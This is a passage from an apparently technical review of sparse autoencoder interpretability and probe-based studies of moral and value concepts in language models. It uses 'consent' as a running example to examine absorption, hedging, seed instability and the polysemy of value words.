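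This decomposition doesn't show that the model itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. On average, 45% of a direction's variance was left unexplained, and in Einstein's case that may include whatever distinguishes him from other famous German scientists. If a latent for surgical consent broke down into "consent" and "surgery", the model might store only those two concepts, and the SAE might have combined them to use fewer active latents. Alternatively, the model might have a separate variable for surgical consent whose direction lies close to those of related concepts. Decomposing the dictionary would not distinguish between these possibilities.

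Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and their methods neither find such units nor identify the right dictionary size. When they used single latents to detect known properties of a text, such as its language or whether a product review was positive, no size was best on all eight datasets. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

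### Absorption where the answer is known

It is easier to test whether a latent misses cases when people agree on what the cases are, as they do for words that start with S but not for "consent". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore studied how SAEs handle the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a probe on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with the most similar latent in published SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The latents' performance varied widely, but no SAE did as well as the probes.

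One latent in an early layer looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a classifier with no misses or false alarms scores 1). But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" itself was active instead. Its cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active. It therefore added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent did on other words.

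Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The narrow latent had absorbed the role of passing to later layers the information that the word starts with S.

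To isolate the cause of absorption, a simulation trained an SAE with four latents on data built from four features at right angles, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly. When one rare feature could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent switched off whenever that rare feature was present. The other two latents were unaffected, as one would expect if this hierarchy triggers absorption.

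To measure absorption in real dictionaries, the researchers looked for words on which the probe identified the correct letter but all the latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it became more common as dictionaries grew and as fewer latents were active at a time. The true rate is probably higher, since the count leaves out words on which several other latents together supply the letter information, or on which the letter's own latent is active but too weak. The count also stops at layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then the model has copied the letter to another token.

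Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a small "l" and a capital "L". Both were easy to find, and a classifier that used them together did clearly better than one that used either alone. Absorption leaves exceptions that nobody would think to look for. A "consent" latent that does not activate when someone consents by ticking a box could look perfect on the passages researchers use to label it.

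The spelling results also support the warning that a missing general latent is only weak evidence that the model lacks a general variable. The probe found one direction that worked for "short" and for other words starting with S, even though the SAE had split these words between latents. To run the same check for "consent", a researcher would first need a set of reliably labelled cases, and people disagree about how to label the difficult ones.

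### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that smaller dictionaries cause a different problem, which they call hedging. A latent tends to take on part of a correlated feature that the dictionary has no room for, as in Dorrell's case of "dog" and "labrador". This happens because the reconstruction error is lower when an SAE gets two features roughly right than when it gets one exactly right.

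One experiment used a single latent and two features at right angles. When the second feature appeared in a fifth of the cases where the first was present, and never without it, the latent tilted towards the second. Its cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. A stronger sparsity penalty did not correct the tilt, because the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent tilted away from the second. When they were independent, it pointed exactly along the first. With a strong enough penalty, it also pointed exactly along the first when the features were only weakly correlated and the second sometimes appeared alone.

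Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the researchers tested for hedging indirectly. If existing latents have been hedging, adding new latents should remove the extra components from them and shift their directions along those of the new latents. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and continued training both versions on the same text. They then measured this shift and subtracted the amount that random directions would produce. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It decreased with size but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

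Researchers added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to represent links to style sheets in the code of web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. Before the addition, this latent had also carried some of the style-sheet signal.

Making the dictionary larger therefore reduces one problem and worsens the other. A small dictionary may have one broad consent latent that is active on most of the right cases, but its direction will also include whatever usually accompanies consent, such as hospitals or legal forms. A larger dictionary may have a consent latent whose direction is cleaner but which does not activate on medical forms. Steering the model with the first latent also pushes it towards hospitals, and monitoring it with the second misses cases.

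### Changing only the random seed

Training an SAE begins from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. SAEs of different sizes could learn different latents simply because the larger one has room for more, but size can't explain any difference in latents between two SAEs that differ only in their seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but from different starting points. The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one and maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On Pythia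 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

Comparing a dictionary with more runs only slightly increased the share of its latents that had a counterpart. With nine dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia, about 35% of one dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, and longer training increased the overlap.

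On average, the unshared latents were harder to describe than the shared ones, but some had very accurate descriptions, so they were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in the other dictionary seemed to respond to fragments of foreign words. A researcher who studies a single dictionary may therefore find a clear latent for some kind of consent that a second run would not have produced, or miss one that a second run would have included.

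Leask and colleagues found much more agreement when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size: 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Their criterion was looser, since it ignored the encoder and let several latents share a counterpart. They also used the older design with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents.

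Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that the pessimism about seeds has gone too far. They measure the agreement between two dictionaries *A* and *B* of *n* latents by

(1/*n*) max Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over matched pairs of latents and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80. About 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

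An average of 0.80 is compatible with the finding that a large minority of latents, or even a majority, fail a strict test. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, ignored the encoder and picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement. They found TopK SAEs more consistent than the older design, while Paulo and Belrose report the reverse. The tuning may explain some of this difference. Still, the results from Song and colleagues show that instability depends partly on how one trains an SAE.

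How closely a latent matches its partner also depends on how common the latent is. The rarest latents, active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens in a million, averaged a cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the few most common averaged 0.96. A general notion such as agreement would have a better chance of recurring than a narrow one such as consent to the reuse of tissue samples.

Song and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true features, which lets one see what agreement between runs is worth.

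| Latents in the SAE | True features | Match with the truth | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, each run recovers the true features well, but the runs agree much less. With twice as many latents as features, there are several good ways to assign latents to a feature, and different runs find different ones. So runs can disagree even when there is a single correct list of features. In the last row, the dictionary is too small, as is more likely for language models, and both scores fall.

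High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In these simulations no feature occurred only when another did, so there was no hierarchy to cause absorption. In the consent example, every run that reached the lowest loss would find the same merged dictionary, which has no latent for consent in general. Song and colleagues call for consistency as a minimum requirement, which seems right, because a latent that appears in only one run out of nine is a weak candidate for the internal correlate of any word. But a latent that appears in all nine may still reflect the penalty more than the model.

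Some of the disagreement between runs may also be less serious than it looks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The subspaces where the unstable latents were concentrated did recur across runs, even though the individual latents did not. Different runs seem to produce different axes for the same region of activation space, much as the axes of a multi-dimensional feature are free to rotate under Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem.

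### Interpretable latents in random networks

So far, the evidence that latents mean something has been that people or language models can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that evidence with a control, applying SAEs to transformers (the standard kind of language model) with random weights. They found that automated scores of how interpretable the latents are did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

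For the usual scores, a language model describes a latent from passages on which the latent is active, and the description is then tested on whether it predicts where else the latent is active. A random network can score well without having learned anything, because it still turns each token into its own list of numbers. The word "consent" therefore produces a recognisable pattern, and an SAE can assign a latent to it. The description "the word *consent*" would be accurate, but only as a description of the text, since the network would have no concept of consent.

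The control doesn't rule out that trained models have latents for more abstract properties than random networks do, because a score based only on how predictable a latent's activity is would not reflect that difference. A more demanding test for "consent" would use passages that never contain the word. It would be hard for token patterns alone to produce a latent that is active both when a patient signs a form and when a dancer takes an offered hand, but inactive when either acts under threat. Researchers would still need to run the same passages through a random network to measure how hard it is.

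### Attempts to repair the dictionary

To reduce these faults, several groups have changed how SAEs are trained. Dalili and Mahdavi use blocks of latents. Others keep single latents and add a loss term that penalizes splitting, absorption or blending.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first 128 latents, for example, must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary:

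loss = Σₘ (‖*h* − *ĥ*ₘ‖² + λ*S*ₘ),

where *ĥ*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and *S*ₘ is their sparsity penalty. A general latent in the innermost group can't easily stay silent on medical consent, because the medical latent in a later group isn't available to cover for it.

But the innermost group is a very small dictionary, so hedging occurs there. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. In the consent example, if the inner group had a single latent, that latent would be active on all three kinds of text, as a general consent latent should be, but its direction would be about 27° away from *p*.

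Absorption and hedging push the encoder in opposite directions, so the same researchers tried to balance them by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they set each group's weight to a fixed fraction of the next larger group's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better results than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on measures of splitting and on tests of how well a few latents detect known properties. They do not expect this to eliminate absorption or hedging, because the right weight can differ between features.

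In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) makes Leask and colleagues' diagnostic tool part of training. He trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE to rebuild the main SAE's directions from a small dictionary. Training penalises the main SAE for each direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds easily, which pushes it towards directions that are harder to express in terms of others.

On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, the penalty reduced the average correlation between pairs of latents by 7.5%, from a starting value of only about 0.0023. It also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. A score for how well descriptions of the latents distinguish real examples from altered ones rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the results for correlation were mixed, but the description score also rose.

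Levinson did not measure whether latents still split as the dictionary grows. In his examples, the penalty divides latents further, in ways he wants. In Gemma, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies" in both recipes and web browsers. The new SAE had one for baking and two for the web, which overlap in meaning. Separating baking from browsers is an improvement, but the two web latents leave it unclear how finely latents should be divided. The descriptions did not always improve either. An ordinary latent for "too" scored 0.73, while the two that replaced it, for "too hot" and "me too", scored 0.68 and 0.17.

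Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, blame the sparsity penalty for looking at one text at a time. Nothing in it requires an SAE to use the same latent for consent in a hospital and consent on a website. Their alternative compares latents over a whole batch of texts. For each latent *i* it finds the latent *j* with the most similar direction, and penalizes the pair by

‖*Z*ᵢ‖ + ‖*Z*ⱼ‖, weighted by cos²(*i*, *j*),

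where *Z*ᵢ lists latent *i*'s activity on every text in the batch, and the weight is zero if the cosine is negative. In the consent example, the separate dictionary pays nothing, because its directions are at right angles. The merged dictionary does pay, because its medical and data latents each have a cosine of 0.71 with *p*. With enough weight on the new penalty, the ranking reverses and the dictionary with a latent for consent in general wins.

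Jin and colleagues report that their method reduces both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse. They also prove, for a pair of latents, that the unweighted penalty rises as the narrow latent takes over more of the broad one's work, provided the broad concept occurs often enough without the narrow one. This condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption cases they checked in dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Even when it holds, a little absorption could survive, because at the median ratio they measured, the condition implies that the penalty begins to counteract absorption only once the narrow latent has taken over about a tenth of the work.

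None of these methods yields canonical units. Each still needs a researcher to choose the dictionary size and the strength of the new term. A poor choice can make things worse, as when Levinson's strongest penalty increased the correlations it was meant to reduce. The methods also build in assumptions about what a good unit is. Jin and colleagues assume that latents with similar directions are fragments of one feature, since distinct features tend to be nearly at right angles. That may often be true, but a model could have similar directions for agreeing freely and for agreeing at all, and a rule about consent would depend on the difference between them. A penalty on similar directions would push the dictionary to merge them.

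## Studies that read moral and value concepts from activations

Researchers who study values usually rely on probes or similar methods, which start from a value word. They don't have to choose a dictionary size, but they do have to decide beforehand what form the word's counterpart in the model can take.

### A direction, a subspace or a composition

The simplest hypothesis is that a model has a single direction for consent, and that an activation's projection onto that direction measures how much the text involves consent. The hypothesis gains support if the same direction works for texts about hospitals, websites and dance floors. The support is stronger if, after a researcher removes that direction from the activations, no new probe can recover whether anyone consented.

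Consent might instead occupy a subspace of more than one dimension, as the days of the week do in some models. Engels and colleagues made this idea prominent in 2024, with hours as one of their examples. On a clock face, the tip of the hour hand is at the same height at three and at nine, so height alone doesn't identify the hour. Height and horizontal position aren't separate features either, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and such a feature is called irreducible. Consent would show evidence of being irreducible if it could be read more accurately from several directions together than from any one of them, and if no choice of axes split those directions into parts that vary independently.

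Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, treat each value as a single direction. They acknowledge the result on hours but reply that their directions succeed in steering, that is, adding them to a model's activations changes its behaviour. This only weakly supports the single-direction view, since a direction inside a larger subspace could also steer a model.

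The third possibility is a composition of simpler features. Suppose a model stores, along three directions at right angles, whether somebody agreed, whether they understood, and whether they were free to refuse. A probe that adds the three readings, each 0 or 1, and sets its threshold at 2.5 would detect valid consent perfectly, even if nothing in the model combines them.

Texts with only some of the three ingredients of consent can distinguish a dedicated direction for consent from a pure composition of the ingredients. If the model has computed consent as a unit, the reading along some direction will stay at 0 until all three ingredients are present. A pure composition has no such direction, because a linear reading adds up the contributions of the ingredients. If each ingredient contributes 0 by itself, the three together also contribute 0.

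### Two methods that give different directions

Even if consent has only one direction, two standard methods can disagree about what it is. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average activation for texts with consent differs from the average for texts without it by (1, 1). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 4.

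The difference-in-means method subtracts one average from the other and returns (1, 1). A linear classifier gives less weight to the noisier number. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best weights are the differences divided by the variances, which gives (1, 0.25). The cosine between the two directions is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / (√2 × √1.0625) ≈ 0.86,

so they lie 31° apart. With equally many texts in each group, the classifier's direction sorts 71% of them correctly and the difference in means 67%.

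The direction (1, 1) is what the presence of consent adds to an activation on average, and (1, 0.25) is the best direction for reading consent from an activation. More data would not make them converge, because they are defined differently. They would coincide if both numbers were equally noisy.

The gap is larger in real models. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) computed both kinds of direction for six moral concepts in a small language model, using the same 32 sentence pairs for both directions of a concept. The cosines between the two directions averaged 0.67 to 0.72 (48° to 44°). Sampling noise probably explains some of that gap. A third method, which did worse than guessing on Wang and colleagues' privacy norm, gave directions whose cosines with the classifier's were only 0.07 to 0.26.

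### Five moral foundations in 14 models

The broadest study of this kind uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five of these concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version further trained to follow instructions.

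For each foundation, the researchers had about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model wrote most of them, and human experts reviewed them. Another set described breaches of mere convention. The direction for care was the average activation on the care scenarios minus the average on the breaches of convention. The researchers then measured how far the readings for Reddit posts that people had labelled with each foundation differed from those for a non-moral baseline.

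The distance between two groups is the average amount by which one group's readings would have to shift to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within a group. The groups were separable in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, with distances between 0.16 and 0.71.

These separations are weak compared with the example with two numbers, where even the worse direction separates its groups by 0.89. Yu and colleagues also report how often a random post about a foundation gets a higher reading than a random baseline post, where guessing would give 50%. For the median base model, the figure was 56% for loyalty, the least separable foundation, and 61% for authority, the most separable. These figures overstate the separation, because each comes from the layer where it was greatest on the same posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the readings pointed the wrong way in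 a third of all layers, though further training reduced this to 4%.

Directions taken from short invented scenarios carry over only weakly to ordinary writing. That is a fairer summary than the paper's own description of the foundations as "highly separable linear axes". The models may well represent the foundations better than this result suggests, because Reddit posts are messy and the last token, where the researchers measured activations, may not summarise the post. A probe trained on Reddit posts might do much better, but its direction would be a different candidate for a foundation's counterpart in the model.

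### Latents for care, and steering with ten at once

Yu and colleagues used published SAEs for four of the models to see what the directions consist of. At every fourth layer, they picked the ten latents whose directions were most similar to each foundation's. GPT-5.1 labelled these latents from the passages that activated them most, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of the labels.

The paper's main example is that latents for "Care" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divide into physical suffering and emotional distress. The latent cited for physical suffering matches its label, "Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity". But the paper's table lists the latent cited for emotional distress under Authority, as one for organisational management. The latent number may be wrong, since the table also has a latent from the same layer for traumatic tragedies. The two cited latents also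 belong to different layers, and therefore to different dictionaries, so the example does not show one dictionary splitting care in two.

Many other latents have labels that fit their moral foundation only loosely. Those listed under "Care" include one for low-calorie food, and those under "Authority" include one for mentions of assistants. A latent can point in roughly the same direction as care without being a component of it. To support the composition hypothesis, the latents should add up to most of the care direction, and each should contribute something that belongs to the concept.

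The steering results are stronger. The researchers added each foundation's direction to the activations while a model answered a moral questionnaire. At the layer that responded best, the score for that foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. When they steered with bundles of ten latents instead, the bundle had at least as large an effect as the original direction in 17 of 20 cases.

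The researchers made each bundle by adding up the ten directions and scaling the sum to length one, so they were comparing two single directions, and the result is not evidence for composition. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest pushes with the bundle also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 or less for the original direction, so part of the bundle's larger effect there may come from disturbing the model more. The comparison does show that at least two directions can each shift a model's answers about care, and that the one built from the difference in means is usually not the stronger one.

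Yu and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends beyond the questionnaire. They pushed the models from authority towards care and scored them on a different inventory of human values. The scores moved as moral psychology predicts in 64 of 84 cases. That is more than the half expected by chance, but the cases are not independent, because some scores are averages of others. On a question about political views, only four of the 14 models moved as predicted.

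### Foundations that overlap

Reblitz-Richardson studies how the moral foundations relate to one another and adds liberty as a sixth. The study covers three models from one family, with up to about 7 billion parameters. It pairs each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation at each layer, it trains a classifier to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones, and uses the classifier's direction to represent the foundation.

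All the classifiers reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences. The angles between their directions are of more interest. If the models represented only whether a text was moral, the six directions would nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1, whereas foundations with nothing in common would give cosines close to 0. In the smallest model, the cosines averaged about 0.26 in the middle layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 75° and a modest shared component.

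For six unrelated control concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, the same method gave cosines that averaged 0.013. The shared component is therefore not something any six classifiers would produce. It could still be emotional charge rather than morality, and the study included no control that would distinguish the two.

Moral foundations theory predicts two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. The directions did not form these clusters at any layer. A statistical test also found no sign of them, but it could not have reached significance, because six foundations divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes 0.10 the lowest possible *p*-value. The stronger evidence against them is that the predicted division never ranked above fourth among the ten.

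The same study tests whether the model represents a dilemma between two foundations by combining its directions for each. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If the model combined the two directions, the direction for such dilemmas would lie in the plane they span. On average, only 11.8% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes of unrelated foundations.

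Each dilemma direction is partly composed of the single-foundation directions, but most of it lies outside them. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remainder as a representation of moral conflict itself. Elsewhere, the paper attributes much of it to style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. Some of the remainder must also be noise, because each dilemma direction is estimated from 16 pairs of texts in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

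### How far the two studies conflict

On a quick reading, one study finds five distinct foundations that people would recognise, while the other finds foundations that overlap and don't follow the theory. Their methods differ in nearly every respect.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from three developers | 3, from one developer |
| Compared with | Breaches of convention | A neutral twin of each sentence |
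| Direction from | Difference in means | Classifier |
| Activation | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Main test | Reddit posts | Further sentences of the same kind |

One study reports perfect classifiers and the other reports readings barely better than guessing, largely because they used different tests. Telling a sentence from its neutral version is much easier than sorting Reddit posts with a direction learned from invented scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson also derived directions from 30 published scenarios, and their cosines with the original directions for the same foundations were only 0.07 to 0.21. Much of the mismatch may be noise, because there were only five scenarios per foundation. Even this much agreement is unlikely to arise by chance in 4,096 dimensions, but it could come from a general moral component, even if the directions shared nothing specific to care or loyalty.

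The choice of comparison texts also affects the overlap. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each concept its own matched sentences, the average cosine between the concepts was 0.53, twice as high as for the moral foundations. Yu and colleagues use one shared set of breaches of convention for all five of their foundations, so cosines from the two designs would not be comparable.

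In the 35 successful cases, "separable" means that a foundation can be distinguished from a baseline, not from the other foundations. When Yu and colleagues compare the foundations with one another, in an appendix, loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models, and fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. The predicted clusters do not appear, so the two studies agree on this point. Yu and colleagues also warn in the appendix against treating the geometry as evidence for or against the theory, but in the conclusion they claim support for the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions.

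The results still disagree about whether sanctity groups with care. In 12 of the 14 models, sanctity is separate from everything else, including care. In the smaller models, care and sanctity are the most consistent pair, appearing in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. The difference could come from the models, the texts or the measure, and finding out would require using both methods on the same model. The clusters may also be unstable. At one typical layer, all the cosines between foundations lie between 0.19 and 0.33, so small errors could rearrange the clusters.

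### Value vectors and value neurons

Two studies from 2025 look for values as defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory lists ten basic ones, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier for each value and used its direction as the "value vector". When they simply asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, the positive examples were full of words like "digital" and "financial". Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive examples, 22 were not among the most frequent in the negative examples. A classifier trained on such texts learns the topic along with the value.

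The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive example so that the characters acted against the value in the same setting. This cut the number of unshared words from 22 to 8, and the resulting vectors steered the model better. The vectors may still encode some of the examples' topic, however. In a late layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top output words for the security vector include "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing".

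To steer, Jin and colleagues move an activation *h* along the classifier's direction just far enough for the classifier to assign the value a chosen probability *P*₀. The required distance is

(log(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − *w* · *h* − *b*) / ‖*w*‖,

and it is zero if the activation already passes. The classifier supplies both the direction and the stopping point, so a flaw in its training texts affects both. The method raised the rate at which GPT-4o judged answers to put the value first. But applied to questions on unrelated subjects such as astronomy, it reduced the model's accuracy from 48% to 27%, close to guessing among four options. A separate filter that switches steering off for unrelated questions restored most of the loss. A vector that promotes security in one setting can therefore do a great deal else in another.

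The vectors for some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, were also similar. Jin and colleagues infer that the model's understanding of values conflicts with people's. A milder explanation is that the vectors share a component, as those for the moral foundations do, and that the model still distinguishes the two values using the rest of each vector.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, look for individual neurons. They group Schwartz's values into four broad dimensions, such as conservation and openness to change. The model answers everyday questions under a description of someone who holds a value, and then under a description of someone who holds its opposite. For each neuron they calculate

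δ = (share of prompts that activate it under the value) − (share under its opposite).

A neuron counts as promoting the value if its δ is above 3 percentage points, and as promoting the opposite value if its δ is below −3. For example, a neuron that is active on 54% of prompts in one condition and 50% in the other would qualify. To test the selection, the researchers amplified the neurons in one group and suppressed those in the other. This shifted the values expressed in the model's answers, in most cases more than editing neurons found by other methods did.

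Using neurons avoids the rotational freedom that affects directions, but which neurons are selected depends on a cut-off. Su and colleagues chose 3% because it kept the effect on values high while text quality held steady. That is sensible for steering, but a cut-off of 2% or 4% would give a different set of neurons that could equally be called "the" conservation neurons. Because the prompt describes the value, some of these neurons may also respond to the description rather than to the value.

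### From moral foundations to consent

None of these four studies set out to find a variable for consent. Yu and colleagues list nearly 70 latents in their tables, and none is labeled "consent". The closest is a latent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for condemning bullying, coercion and abuse, which they classify under care. Their definition of fairness mentions rights and autonomy, and Reblitz-Richardson has a separate foundation for liberty, so a passage about consent could reasonably fall under care, fairness or liberty.

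A researcher applying these methods to consent would first have to choose what to contrast it with. If she chooses refusal, a coerced yes will probably score high on the resulting direction, since the person did agree. If she chooses coerced agreement, the same yes will score low. If she chooses neutral texts, the direction may pick up features common to all discussions of permission, including those about its absence. All three directions could pass tests on new texts of the same kind, and the word "consent" doesn't determine which contrast to use.

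## How the representation of a value word changes with context

The right contrast also depends on the kind of consent, because doctors, courts and websites all use the word but set different conditions for it.

| Kind of consent | What usually makes it valid | Can the person withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | The patient understands the risks and agrees freely | Yes |
| Sexual | Each person agrees freely at the time | Yes, at any moment |
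| Data protection (EU law) | The person knows the purpose and takes a clear action, such as ticking a box | Yes, at any time |
| Contractual | The person signs or accepts, often without reading the terms | Usually only if the other side agrees |
| "Consent of the governed" | Disputed: perhaps voting, perhaps just staying in the country | Disputed |

These could be one concept with local conditions. In each case, somebody's agreement makes it acceptable to do or demand something that would otherwise wrong them, and law or custom determines how much they must know and whether they can change their mind. But the cases might also differ enough to be several concepts. Governments claim to have the consent of millions of people without asking them. A contract binds the person who consents to it, while a patient who agrees to surgery has no duty to go through with it.

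Aristotle's example of "healthy" suggests an intermediate case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a primary sense with other senses defined in terms of it. A healthy diet, for example, promotes health in people. The political sense of "consent" might depend on the personal one in the same way, if a legitimate government is one that people would agree to live under.

### Puns as a test of meaning

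Linguists distinguish homonymy, where one word has unrelated meanings, from polysemy, where the meanings are related. "Bank" is a homonym because riverbanks have nothing to do with lending money. "Chicken" is polysemous because the meat comes from the bird. The boundary is not sharp, as Liu explains in *Polysemy and Philosophy* (2025), because speakers disagree about which meanings are related and may no longer see the connection between meanings that share an origin.

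A common test for whether a word has two meanings is to use it once for both and see whether the sentence sounds like a pun. A person can be in therapy or in the Mafia, but "in therapy and the Mafia" sounds like a joke. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* sets out the reasoning: nobody can use a word with two interpretations at once, so a sentence that requires it should sound wrong, and a sentence that sounds fine is evidence of a single meaning. "She consented to the operation and to the hospital's use of her records" sounds normal, while "The patient consented to the operation and the nation to its government" is more strained.

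Passing the test doesn't show that a word has only one sense. "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos" sounds fine, although the content is interesting and the object is heavy. Moldovan discusses Viebahn's argument that such tests detect only homonymy, and defends a more qualified view that treats regular polysemy, such as using an animal's name for its meat, separately from irregular polysemy. The result can also depend on the rest of the sentence. In Liu's examples, it sounds fine to say that a school caught fire "when celebrating students' graduation" but not "when visiting the museum", even though both sentences seem to combine the building with the people in it. So the test gives good reason to think that "consent" in medicine and "consent" to data use are not homonyms, but it can't show whether they share one sense or have two closely related ones.

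Linguists also disagree about what speakers store for a polysemous word. Liu describes several options, including a single entry that lists every sense separately and a minimal core meaning that context fills in. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) cites Ruhl's argument that even "bear" and "hit" each have a single underspecified meaning. A language model could likewise have a separate variable for each kind of consent or one variable for all of them.

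### One word, many activations

Older tools such as Word2Vec gave every word a single fixed vector. Under one mathematical model, which *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) summarizes, that vector is roughly an average over the word's senses,

*v* ≈ *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *pₛ* is how often sense *s* occurs and *vₛ* is a hypothetical vector for it. A transformer also starts from one fixed vector per token, but its attention heads then add information from other tokens. At each layer, a head compares the current token with the others it can see, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of what they carry.

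Suppose the vector for "consent" starts as (1, 0, 0). If "surgeon" appears earlier in the text, an attention head adds (0, 0.6, 0), and if "website" appears, it adds (0, 0, 0.6). The resulting activations, (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0.6), are 43° apart, but their first coordinate is 1 in both. Two uses of a word can therefore have quite different activations and still share a variable.

In most models that generate text, the activations on a word depend only on that word and the text before it. If one text begins "Consent to surgery" and another "Consent to cookies", the activations on "consent" are identical at every layer. They first differ at "surgery" and "cookies". A researcher who reads activations only on the value word will therefore miss any context that comes after it.

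### Which layers separate senses

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models on homonyms, with ten sentences for each meaning. At every layer they calculated

score = (similarity within a meaning) − (similarity across meanings),

where similarity is 90° minus the angle between two activations, corrected for how similar random words are. A score of 10 means that uses with different meanings are about ten degrees further apart than uses with the same meaning.

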